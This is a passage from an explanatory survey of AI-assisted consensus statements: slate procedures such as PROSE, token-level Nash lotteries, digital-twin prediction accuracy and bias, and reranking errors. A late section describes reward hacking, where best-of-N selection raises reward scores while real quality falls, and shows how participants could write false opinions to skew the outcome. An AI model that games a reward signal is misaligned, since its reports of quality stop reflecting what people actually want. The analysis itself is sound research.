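The generative query was harder to implement. Statements from a single prompt changed with its wording and the order of the participants, depended little on r, and were bland for large groups. So the team had GPT-4 write statements for various subsets of the remaining participants and kept the one with the best predicted r-th highest score, another use of reranking. The most useful subsets consisted of a random participant and the five or ten others who seemed to agree with that person most. In a test with 40 participants at a time, statements from these clusters were the most reliable but had the best predicted score only about a third of the time, so the other sources were worth keeping. The 8,000 predictions for that test cost around $500 at the time.

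Four of the five statements on the final slate were about privacy or the user's control over data, and the fifth was that chatbots must not give false or misleading information. This repetition matches the participants' opinions fairly well, since by the team's own count, 72 of the 100 had raised privacy or user control without prompting.

A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the five statements. The team matched twenty of them to each statement to maximise the total rating. Of the 100, 75 said their matched statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than their own. This is good evidence for the guarantee. A valid complaint would need twenty people without a perfect match, so twenty of the remaining 25 would have to prefer the same new statement. At least thirteen of those twenty would already have a statement that "mostly"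 captured their opinion, so all twenty would have to find the new one perfect.

It is less clear that the procedure produced these results. Each participant's score was in effect their rating of the best of five statements, and the study had no rival slate for comparison. GPT-4 wrote one of the example statements, which said that chatbots should always offer an opt-out, without reading any opinions, yet 49 of the first 100 participants rated it "perfect". The team warns against comparing the two samples, because the first had spent much longer thinking about the subject. Still, five generic statements might together have done nearly as well. The team notes that each matched group clearly preferred its own statement, but the matching itself would produce most of that pattern.

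Another version of the paper applies the procedure to abortion policy, a much harder subject, with samples balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. Of 100 participants, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a slate of five statements. It is hard to imagine any single statement on abortion achieving this, and the result makes a better case for slates than the pilot on chatbots does.

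### Imperfect queries and a word budget

The 2023 guarantee holds only if queries are answered perfectly, which no language model does. It also fixes the number of statements in advance and ignores their length. The sequel by Boehmer and colleagues addresses these problems.

The slate is now limited to a total of B words instead of a fixed number of statements, and a group of people controls a share of the words equal to its share of the population. If 100 people have 200 words, each controls two, and a statement of 30 words needs 15 supporters. A group can complain only if its share is large enough to cover the text it wants. A large group can use its share for one detailed statement or several short ones. If nine people out of ten hold one view, statements expressing that view must take up nine tenths of the words.

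The new procedure starts at the top of the rating scale and looks for a statement that enough people score at that level, with longer statements needing more people. It tries short statements first, then longer ones. When it finds one, it adds the statement and removes the people counted toward that requirement. If no statement of any length has enough support, it moves down a level. The generative query now maximises the number of supporters at a given level, whereas the 2023 version maximised the score at a given rank.

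Four numbers describe how inaccurate the answers to the queries can be. A predicted score may be off by up to β points. A generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one has, and those supporters may like it up to δ points less than the level requested. The model may also search only among texts shorter than the limit by a factor μ, which the team included because GPT-4o tended to write less than it was allowed.

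The procedure doesn't need these numbers as inputs, and its guarantee weakens gradually as they get worse. A group has a valid complaint only if it is 1/(γμ) times larger than it would otherwise need to be, and if every member's own statement falls more than 2β + δ points short of the threshold. The prediction error counts twice because it can hide a good statement and also make a poor one look acceptable. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ and that the size factor is nearly the best possible.

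With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8, the guarantee rules out only complaints from groups about 1.6 times the normal size with a shortfall of more than three points, which is weak on a scale from 1 to 6. β must also be at least as large as the worst prediction error for any person and any statement, and a language model has no guaranteed limit on that error. One very inaccurate prediction is enough to make the guarantee nearly meaningless, even if all the others are excellent.

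Typical results should be better than the worst case. In simulations with 60 artificial voters and five issues, the procedure never violated the exact guarantee when the queries were perfect. With errors of β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, it violated it in 45 of 100 cases, but on average the violations were much milder than the theorem allows.

### A test without people

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a word limit. It uses GPT-4o for both queries. PROSE predicts how far a person agrees with a statement. Because the model tended to favour short, generic statements, PROSE then subtracts up to one point if the statement leaves out the details of what that person wrote.

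The tests of PROSE used three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words, and suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, for improving their city, with a limit of 164 words. They compared PROSE with four other methods: a version of PROSE with up to five statements of any length, which is closest to the 2023 approach; a method that clusters people and writes a statement for each cluster; a single prompt containing everyone's text; and a single prompt that gives only the topic. The table shows people's mean score for their matched statement, from 1 to 6, followed by the percentage of 100 sampled alternative statements that would justify a complaint.

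| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, only extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clusters | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
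| One prompt with the topic only | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE had the highest mean score in every comparison, and 14 of its 16 leads were statistically significant at the 5% level. It beat the version with five statements even though that version's slates were two to three times as long. Five statements were apparently too few to cover the range of opinion, while PROSE could divide its words among as many groups as it found.

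The scores, however, came from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the texts. To keep the evaluation independent, the team used a different prompt that made the model reason before scoring. They report that the resulting scores correlate only weakly with the ones PROSE uses. This means the evaluation didn't simply repeat PROSE's own scoring, but it also raises doubts about accuracy, because two accurate measures of the same opinions would agree. The obesity drug results add to these doubts, since the prompt containing no reviews scored higher than the one containing all of them.

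The percentages also need caution because the alternative statements came from PROSE's own run, so PROSE had already considered them and the other methods had not. On the other hand, the team used the evaluator's own scores to match people to the single-prompt slates, and doing the same for PROSE would have raised its mean by around 15%. A trial in which people rate slates from all five methods would settle more than any refinement of the scoring.

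### When somebody has to decide

The neighbours' council can set only one speed limit for a given road. If it receives the slate of A and C, it still has to choose, and the aggregation rules disagree again. A has the higher mean and product, while C has the higher lowest score. The slate also omits B, which the Nash rule would have picked from the original three. This is a general risk with slates, because the procedure looks for texts that n/k people like very much and tends to leave out a compromise that everybody could accept but few would put first. A council that wanted a compromise would have been better off with the sixteen drafts of the 2022 system.

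However, a single statement can make a divided group look united. A council that reads only B would not learn that most of the street wants 20 mph everywhere, or that someone's living depends on the main roads. For a body that is still gathering views, the slate is more useful and gives a more honest picture of the group. The balance condition also shows roughly how many people support each position. Boehmer and colleagues see their system as a way to inform decisions, not to make them.

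A group can act on a whole slate of statements only if they can all be carried out together. Each of the five statements on chatbots names a different "most important rule", but a company could follow all of them. Five statements on abortion would probably include some that no law could satisfy together, and a legislature would have to pick one, write a compromise or, less plausibly, draw lots. Money can be divided among several projects, and Boehmer and colleagues hope eventually to apply the method to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. A slate of projects that fits the budget would already be a decision. But the language model would have to invent projects that residents want and estimate what they cost, which the team considered beyond GPT-4o.

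A body that must act on an indivisible question could use both methods in turn, first publishing a slate so people can check that their view is on it, and then drafting a single text that answers each statement. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar process to make the slate itself more legitimate, in which participants and language models both propose statements in each round and people vote for the winner. The method would then rely much less on predicted scores, but every round would take up the participants' time, and the method would be much less able to handle very large groups.

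## Building a statement token by token under a welfare rule

Reranking can't help a participant who dislikes every draft, because it only chooses among finished drafts. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson instead apply the welfare rule while the statement is being written. They argue that a language model working alone controls the agenda, because it determines which drafts the rule can compare. Blair had set out the approach a few months earlier in a master's thesis, *Deliberative Machines* (2025).

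### A tree of statements

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt. Blair and Larson represent each person by the same model with a different prompt, which contains the question, that person's opinion and an instruction to write a statement reflecting only that opinion. After "The limit should be 20 mph", the model with the driver's prompt might give "near" a probability of 0.2 and "everywhere" 0.01. These probabilities serve as the scores, so the method doesn't require training a reward model.

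Another copy of the model, the reference model, reads everyone's opinions and proposes the B most likely next tokens. Each of those leads to B more, and so on. The result is a tree that starts from an empty page, and each complete path through it is a statement. If π_i(a | s) is the probability that person i's version gives token a after the text s, the person's score for a whole statement X is

log P_i(X) = Σ log π_i(a | s), summed over the tokens of X.

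P_i(X) is the probability that person i's version would write exactly X. The "MDP" in the title stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices in which each choice earns a reward and leads to a new situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the reward is the log-probability of the next token.

The reference model still has considerable influence over which words can be chosen. With B = 2, only its two top-ranked words can appear at a given point, even if the whole group would have liked another word much more.

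### A lottery in the core

The first method gives every statement in the tree a probability p(X) and draws one at random. If u_i is the list of person i's probabilities P_i(X), that person's expected score is u_i·p, the sum of p(X) × P_i(X) over all statements. The method chooses the lottery that maximises

Σ log(u_i·p), summed over the n people.

This is the Nash rule applied to expected scores, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The rule divides probability among the statements, just as it divided airtime among the stations in Moulin's radio example.

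The lottery uses probabilities because the Nash rule needs positive scores and log-probabilities are negative. Treating the negative logs as costs would not work either. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues explain in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) that the fairness standard behind the method fails for costs, because a group that picks its own outcome also imposes costs on everyone outside it.

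That standard is the ex-ante core. A lottery p is in the core if no group S can find another lottery p′ with

(|S|/n) × (u_i·p′) ≥ u_i·p for every member of S, and strictly greater for at least one.

Two people out of five are entitled to two fifths of the probability. They have a valid complaint if they could use that share on a lottery of their own, get nothing from the rest, and end up with at least one of them better off and neither worse off. "Ex ante" means the test applies before the draw. Once statement A has been drawn, the driver must accept it.

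Blair and Larson use the definition from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018). That paper points out that, for a group of one, the definition requires each person to get at least 1/n of the score their favourite outcome would give them. For the whole group, it requires that no other lottery be better for someone and worse for nobody. A single statement can't guarantee even the first condition. If two people each care about a different outcome and get nothing from the other's, choosing either outcome leaves one of them with zero.

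The proof that the Nash lottery is in the core takes a few lines. At the maximum, shifting a little probability towards any other lottery p′ cannot raise the sum of logs. Differentiating gives

Σ (u_i·p′)/(u_i·p) ≤ n.

Suppose a group S had a valid complaint. Each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and one member's would be larger, so the group's ratios would add up to more than n. Because nobody's ratio is negative, the total over everyone would also exceed n, and the inequality would fail.

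### Two people and two statements

Take the driver, one of his neighbours, and the statements A (20 mph on every road) and B (20 mph near schools and shops). Real values of P_i(X) are tiny, but multiplying all of one person's scores by a constant doesn't change the Nash lottery, so whole numbers will do:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 6 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 3 |

If p is the probability of A, the neighbour's expected score is 1 + 5p and the driver's is 3 − 2p. The sum log(1 + 5p) + log(3 − 2p) is greatest when 5/(1 + 5p) = 2/(3 − 2p), which gives p = 0.65. The expected scores are then 4.25 for the neighbour and 1.7 for the driver.

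Neither the neighbour nor the driver has a complaint alone, because each is entitled to only half the probability. Putting that half on A would give the neighbour 3, and putting it on B would give the driver 1.5, which are less than their expected scores of 4.25 and 1.7. They have no joint complaint either, because any change in p helps one and hurts the other. Cookson and colleagues give a quick check. For every statement the lottery might draw, the ratios of people's scores to their expected scores must add up to exactly n. Here 6/4.25 + 1/1.7 = 2, and 1/4.25 + 3/1.7 = 2.

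The utilitarian rule would choose A every time, because A's total is 7 and the alternative's is 4. The driver would get 1 from this, but he could block it because his own half of the probability is worth 1.5 to him.

To turn the lottery into a rule for writing, let P*(s) be the total probability that the best lottery gives to all statements beginning with the text s. After s, the model writes token a with probability

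π*(a | s) = P*(s followed by a) / P*(s).

A and B both begin "The limit should be 20 mph", so the model writes those words with probability 1. It then writes "on" with probability 0.65 or "near" with probability 0.35, and either choice fixes the rest. Multiplying the fractions along a path cancels everything except the probability of the finished statement, so writing token by token gives the same lottery. This method has no advantage over drawing a whole statement, because anyone who has computed the lottery already has the full list.

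### The size of the tree

The obstacle to computing the lottery is the number of statements, m, because a tree with two options per token and statements of 50 tokens has 2⁵⁰ leaves, more than a thousand trillion. Scoring the statements requires n × m × L token scores, where L is the length of a statement. Solving for the lottery to within an error of ε then takes time proportional to nm/ε. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) shows that an almost optimal lottery is almost in the core, so approximate solutions are acceptable.

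Blair and Larson suggest having the model choose among blocks of several tokens. With three options for each of five ten-token blocks, only 243 statements are possible. The core guarantee then covers only complaints about those 243. They also prove that the loss of Nash welfare from this shortcut has no upper limit, since the blocks may leave out the one statement everybody likes. Reranking also starts from much the same kind of list of texts supplied by a language model.

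They tested the lottery on a toy tree with three tokens at each of four steps, giving 81 statements. Random vectors represented the people, and a parameter controlled how strongly each person favoured some tokens over others. For each way of choosing statements, they looked for the group that could gain most by using its own share of the probability, and recorded the factor by which all its members could improve. A factor above 1 means the group can block. The Nash lottery stayed at 1 at every level of polarisation, as the theorem requires. Drawing statements uniformly became steadily easier to block as polarisation rose. Always choosing the statement with the highest total became far easier to block, on a chart whose scale runs to 100,000.

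Factors that large are possible because the scores are products of probabilities, and they would make the lottery behave oddly with real text. Suppose each of five people has a favourite statement that is almost worthless to the others, and a compromise is also available. If everyone values the compromise at more than a fifth of their favourite, the lottery always picks it. If everyone values it at less than a fifth, the compromise has no chance and each favourite has a 20% chance, which is a random dictatorship: a person is chosen at random and gets the statement they want. In a 50-token statement, a fivefold difference in probability requires each token to be only about 3% more likely on average, so a trivial difference in wording could switch the lottery from one outcome to the other. Blair and Larson did not run the lottery on real opinions.

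### Searching for a single statement

When a group needs one definite text, the second method applies the egalitarian rule to log-likelihoods. Blair and Larson use two shortcuts because they cannot check the minimum of log P_i(X) for every statement X.

Finite lookahead explores all continuations d tokens deep, finds the one whose lowest individual score is highest, and writes only its first token before repeating the search from the longer text. A shorter search can choose a cautious opening over a better statement that starts badly. Suppose the neighbour's model gives the opening "20 mph" a probability of 0.7 and the driver's gives it 0.2, while both give "The council should" 0.3. A one-step search picks "The council should". If "near schools" can follow "20 mph" with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the two-step scores are 0.42 for the neighbour and 0.18 for the driver. If the best continuation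 of "The council should" has a probability of 0.5 for both, its two-step score is 0.15 for each. A two-step search therefore picks "20 mph", because its lowest score is 0.18 rather than 0.15.

The published pseudocode would undo this advantage. It compares continuations of *up to* d tokens by their total log-likelihood, which an extra token can never raise. A single token therefore always scores at least as high as any continuation that extends it, so the search never looks more than one step ahead. Comparing only continuations of equal length fixes this.

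Beam search keeps several partial statements, four in the main experiments. It extends each with the proposed tokens, scores each result by how well it serves the worst-off person, keeps the best four and repeats. A partial statement that scores poorly at first can still lead to a good one, but only if it stays among the four. After either search, a final prompt asks the model to repair a broken or repetitive ending. Neither search is guaranteed to come near the best statement in the tree.

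### The Llama experiment

Blair and Larson took three questions and the participants' opinions from the data DeepMind published with the Habermas Machine. The questions were whether we live in a golden age of democracy, whether the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger or weaker, and whether it is okay to use animals for food. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, for every role.

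They measured success by egalitarian perplexity:

EPPL(X) = the highest value, over all people, of exp(−log P_i(X) / L).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A value of 3 means that the person's version of the model gave the tokens an average probability of one third. The measure is the highest perplexity among the people, so lower is better.

The search methods had three rivals. Best-of-4 drew four ordinary drafts and kept the one with the lowest EPPL. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine wrote four candidates and went through one round of critiques, which the model wrote on people's behalf. The third was the statement that the original machine had produced for the real group. The figures are averages over three runs:

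| Method | Democracy | Europe | Animals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | **2.87** |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best-of-4 | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

The order closely follows how directly each method optimizes EPPL, so it is less decisive than it looks. Beam search discards partial statements based on their EPPL so far, computed with the same model that later scores the result. Best-of-4 uses EPPL once, at the end. Neither version of the Habermas Machine uses it. Blair and Larson add that the original machine may score worst because a different model, Chinchilla, wrote its statements.

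The methods also used very different amounts of computing. The paper gives no running times, but we can make a rough estimate for five people and a 50-token statement. Beam search runs four partial texts through six versions of the model for every token, or about 1,200 runs. An ordinary draft takes 50 runs to write and five to score, so 1,200 runs would produce about 22 drafts. Lookahead with two options and a depth of four takes about 4,500 runs, enough for about 80 drafts, unless it reuses work from one step to the next. Comparing either method with the best of four drafts therefore favors the search, because it uses much more computing.

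### The Gemma experiment

An appendix reports a harder test, which uses five other questions and Google's Gemma 2 9B to write the statements. Gemma scored the statements, and so did Llama, which was not used in the search. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked the six methods' statements from each group member's point of view, and the last column gives the average of the worst rank from any member's point of view. Lower is better in every column.

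| Method | EPPL by Gemma | EPPL by Llama | Worst rank (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | **7.43** | **7.58** | **3.33** |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search did nearly as well as best-of-50 when Gemma scored the statements, but worse than best-of-5 when Llama did, so much of its advantage was specific to the model used for the search. Best-of-20, which uses about as much compute as beam search, scored 6.92 with Gemma and 7.32 with Llama, better than beam search on both. Small differences in these figures mean little with only five questions and three runs of each, but the results don't suggest that searching token by token works better than drawing more drafts.

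The judge also ranked both methods' statements poorly. Random ranking would have given an average worst rank of about 5.0 in a group of three and 5.2 in a group of four, so beam search did about as well as chance and lookahead did worse.

A wider beam, which keeps more partial statements, didn't help either. Widening the beam from four to eight raised EPPL from 7.84 to 12.56 with Gemma and from 10.16 to 12.69 with Llama. When the judge ranked four widths, the widest had an average worst rank of 3.93, so almost every time at least one person in the group liked it least. Blair and Larson suspect that the search discards good statements because their openings score badly, which is the problem lookahead is meant to solve.

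The judge's ranks also cast doubt on EPPL itself. Best-of-5 had a much better EPPL than the prompted Habermas Machine with Gemma (9.75 against 17.11), but the judge ranked them almost equally (5.33 and 5.40).

### Likelihood in place of approval

P_i(X) is the probability that a model writes X when asked to express person i's opinion. This can differ from the person's approval of X, because people often approve of sentences they would never have written, and a model can assign a high probability to a sentence that contradicts their opinion.

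Beam search's statement on democracy, for example, opens by denying that we live in a golden age, although two of the five participants had said that we do. The rest is a general appeal to uphold democratic principles. Suppose that, for someone who had answered yes, the word "not" has a probability of 0.02 where an agreeable word would have had 0.5. Although "not" reverses the answer to the question, it raises the statement's perplexity for that person by only about 7%, because it is one of 45 equally weighted tokens.

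The measure favours generic wording. The team also ran the methods once on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green. Beam search scored 3.29, best-of-4 scored 6.17 and the prompted Habermas Machine scored 14.08, where lower is better. The Habermas Machine's statement was the most specific, with traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights. Beam search's statement named broad needs such as housing, roads and public transport, and left out high-speed internet, which came first in the other two statements. A concrete proposal is improbable for everyone who didn't make it, even if they would welcome it. The measure therefore pushes a large group towards the bland statements that the Habermas Machine's makers also worry about.

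Length distorts the scores too. A total log-likelihood favours short statements, because every token lowers it. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that bias but can reward padding, since stock phrases are easy to predict. Lookahead's statement on Europe ends with three consecutive sentences beginning with "Let's", including "Let's put the past behind us".

A partial remedy is to measure how much a person's opinion changes a token's probability, rather than the probability itself. Blair and Larson do this in a separate test, which compares a model given a user's profile with one given a blank profile. With a profile stating that it was morning, the largest change came where the options were spaghetti or pancakes, and three other hand-written examples gave similar results. The search uses raw log-probabilities, but using this difference as the reward instead would cancel the effect of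 fluency, which is common to every version of the model.

Likelihoods are also lower overall for some people than for others, which matters under the egalitarian rule. If someone writes in an unusual style, the model may assign every statement a low likelihood for that person, and the search will then optimize for that person alone. The lottery doesn't have this weakness, and it has a natural zero, although a probability of zero doesn't mean that the person disapproves.

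The paper's only human ratings come from the 42 people who had written about abortion, and they rated existing statements that neither method had produced. Even when the model saw a person's full opinion, the rank correlation between likelihood and ratings was at most about 0.4, which Blair and Larson call "somewhat low". The test also compared statements for one person at a time, so it can't show whether the method identifies the least satisfied member of a group.

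The version published in May 2026 still has no human ratings of the statements produced by the search, and Blair and Larson advise using such statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions. A small first trial could show the members of each group one statement from beam search and one chosen from about twenty ordinary drafts, without saying which is which, and compare the lowest rating each statement receives.

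## Prediction errors and strategic opinions

All these systems choose a text by estimating what people would think of it. The estimate can be wrong because the model makes an error about someone's views, or because someone wrote an opinion to skew the estimate. Either way, the group may get a statement it would not have chosen if its members had read all the drafts.

### How well models predict individuals

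Detailed knowledge of a person improves a model's predictions only slightly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" meant to answer new questions as that person would. The twins and the participants then answered the same questions in 19 studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms. On answers converted to a seven-point scale, the twins were off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 1.6 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 2.2 for random answers. A model given only fourteen demographic facts about each person did as well as the twins.

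The full record did help the model tell people apart. For each question, the team checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model had only demographics. The correlation was still weak, and it was lower on political questions. The egalitarian rule depends on this kind of comparison between people because it has to find the least satisfied person. A ranked ballot depends only on the order in which one person places several texts, which a model can get right even if it misjudges how much that person likes all of them.

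The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. A random sample of ten people would estimate a large population's average about as accurately.

Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results overall from the older GPT-4.1. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on the long-running American General Social Survey. None beat a lookup by demographic group, which was right 58.9% of the time, while a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On questions about values asked in many countries, the models fell 14 to 22 points below the lookup when prompted for a single answer. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, which did not always beat a method based only on how similar the questions are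 in meaning.

Digital twins built from interviews seem to predict people's answers better than those built from demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises earlier work in which interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, against 0.74 for demographic ones. A score of 1 means a twin predicts a person's answers as well as that person's own earlier answers do. Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

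A consensus system has an easier task than most of these twins, because it is given the person's opinion on the question the statement addresses. A person's views on other subjects are a poor substitute. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models could predict which side users of a debating website would take. On a measure where guessing scores about 50, the models averaged 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with the user's earlier positions and 57.8 with both. Earlier choices between chatbot replies don't help much either. In *EXACT* (2026), reward models trained separately for ten users, on about 20 choices each, correctly predicted between 50% and 59% of those users' other choices.

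Training on the right kind of data helps more. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints a 2024 analysis of an experiment run during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 participants chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. After fine-tuning on half of the participants, the best of six models predicted 77% of the other half's choices from their demographics. The models were mostly more accurate than simply assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. The choices of 5% of the participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with everyone, and adding predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. Extending a real sample with predictions in this way is a more modest use of them than replacing the sample.

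Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a more lenient standard, under which a model is a good representative if the group decision is the same as it would have been with the real person. By this standard, many errors are harmless. If the model gives the driver a 2 for statement B instead of a 3, the choice stays the same under all three rules. But if it gives him a 2 for statement A instead of a 1, an error of the same size, A's product doubles and the Nash choice moves from B to A.

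### Whose approval the model misses

Predictions are more accurate for some groups than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. All six models in the Brazilian experiment predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites evidence that more detailed personal information removes much of this bias, but the twins still showed these gaps with 500 answers to draw on.

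Good overall accuracy can hide large errors for particular groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how survey respondents had voted in three American presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 85% of the time, and its predicted Democratic share was 3 points off overall. But the predicted share was 10.6 points too low for men and 3.5 points too high for women, which greatly exaggerated the real difference between them. It was 13.5 points too high for Native Americans, though that group had only 89 people.

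Asking the model again did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of respondents. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community doubled the error for Native Americans, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest gender error by 42%, but leaving race out raised the average racial error by about as much. If a system reads only written opinions, nobody has to choose which demographic labels to include, though a model may still infer them from how someone writes.

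*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a reward model may also misinterpret people who write little or use non-standard English, and so favour more articulate participants. There is less direct evidence for this than for the demographic gaps, but it is consistent with the test on abortion opinions in the previous section, where predictions improved as the model was given more of each person's writing.

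The effect on the group's choice depends on the rule. When a model knows little about a person, it tends to fall back on a typical answer, and the twins' answers did vary less than people's on 94% of outcomes. Suppose the driver writes one vague sentence, so the model moves his predicted scores part of the way towards his neighbours':

| Distance moved | Driver's predicted scores for A, B, C | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
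|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 4 | A | B | C |
| 20% | 2.2, 3.6, 4 | A | A | C |
| 50% | 4, 4.5, 4 | A | A | B |
| 80% | 5.8, 5.4, 4 | A | A | A |

The utilitarian rule already chose A, so the error doesn't change its choice. The Nash rule is the most sensitive to the error here and stops choosing B once the scores have moved 14% of the way. The egalitarian rule keeps its original choice until 33%, then chooses B, and chooses A from 67%. If the model is bad enough, all three rules follow the majority, so choosing a rule that is meant to protect dissenters makes no difference.

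Stereotyping causes the opposite error, in which the model predicts dissent that doesn't exist. Suppose the fifth neighbour drives for a living but wants 20 mph everywhere, and would rate A, B and C at 7, 6 and 4 like everyone else. If the model instead predicts a typical driver's ratings of 1, 3 and 4, the egalitarian rule chooses C, which all five people rate three points below A, and the Nash rule chooses B. The utilitarian rule still chooses A, everyone's favourite.

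### Why the winning draft looks better than it is

Reranking adds its own error because it picks the draft with the highest predicted score, and a draft can score high through luck. Suppose sixteen drafts are equally good and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The winner's predicted score will then be too high by 1.77s on average, since that is the expected value of the largest of the sixteen errors.

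In this case the group loses nothing, since any draft would have been as good, but the winner's predicted score is too high. If the drafts' true quality varies as much as the errors do, reranking still helps, but the winner is only 1.25s better than a typical draft, half the predicted 2.5s.

Unequal errors make this worse for the people whose approval the model predicts least accurately. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of half a point for each of the four neighbours and one point for the driver, and the utilitarian rule chooses among sixteen equally good drafts. On average, the winning draft's predicted score is 0.3 points too high for each neighbour and 1.25 too high for the driver. The driver's approval is overestimated four times as much even though his errors are only twice as large, because each person's share of the overestimate is proportional to the variance of their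 errors.

With errors like these, more drafts never make the choice worse on average. But real reward models also make rare, large errors, which are more likely to turn up in a larger batch. If one draft in a hundred is a bad text that the model greatly overrates, a batch of sixteen has a 15% chance of containing at least one, a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance, and a batch of a thousand is almost certain to contain one. The score then keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which engineers call reward hacking or over-optimisation.

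*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where the accuracy of the highest-reward answer rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N selection must suffer from reward hacking when N is large. The turning point may be quite different for group statements because, unlike arithmetic problems, they have no right answers. In Blair and Larson's tests, a model judge still preferred the best of fifty drafts to the best of ten, which suggests that sixteen drafts are not too many.

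One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models separately and use their average or lowest score. This removes errors that the models don't share, but models that learned from the same participants may all make the same error about the driver. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that ensembles and similar methods have had varying success. It studies a softer form of selection, which usually picks a high-scoring candidate but not always the highest.

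*From Curiosity to Caution* instead applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of treating uncertain estimates as low. In a group, this penalty can also shift influence between people. If the model is unsure about one person and subtracts the same amount from all of that person's scores, that person may appear to be the worst off under every draft. The egalitarian rule would then choose a draft based on the model's least certain predictions.

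The safest remedy is to ask people. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that answers survey questions for crowd workers when its confidence is above 75% and otherwise asks them. On a seven-point scale, its predictions were off by 1.22 points overall and by 0.97 when it was confident, which implies an error of about 1.5 on the questions it left to the workers. Its confidence therefore helps identify the more accurate predictions, but the workers still had to answer 49% of the questions, and an error of 0.97 is about as large as the gap between A and B for most of the neighbours.

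Having people vote on a shortlist, as in the Habermas Machine, takes less effort and corrects the error if the model overrated a draft on the list. But the four drafts with the highest predicted mean approval may include none that the driver likes, so an operator who distrusts the predictions might reserve a place for the draft with the highest predicted minimum approval.

### Writing a more extreme opinion

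So far the neighbours have been honest. But each person's predicted scores depend on what that person writes, so anyone can try to change them. Each of the following false opinions gets its author a statement that he likes better:

| Rule | Honest choice | False opinion | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | The driver writes that B would be ideal, and his predicted score for it rises from 3 to 7 | B |
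| Nash | B | One of the four writes that B is a feeble half-measure, and his score for it falls from 6 to 3 | A |
| Egalitarian | C | One of the four writes that only A is tolerable, and his scores for B and C fall to 1 | A |

In the last row, all three statements have a lowest score of 1, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A, whose other scores are all 7.

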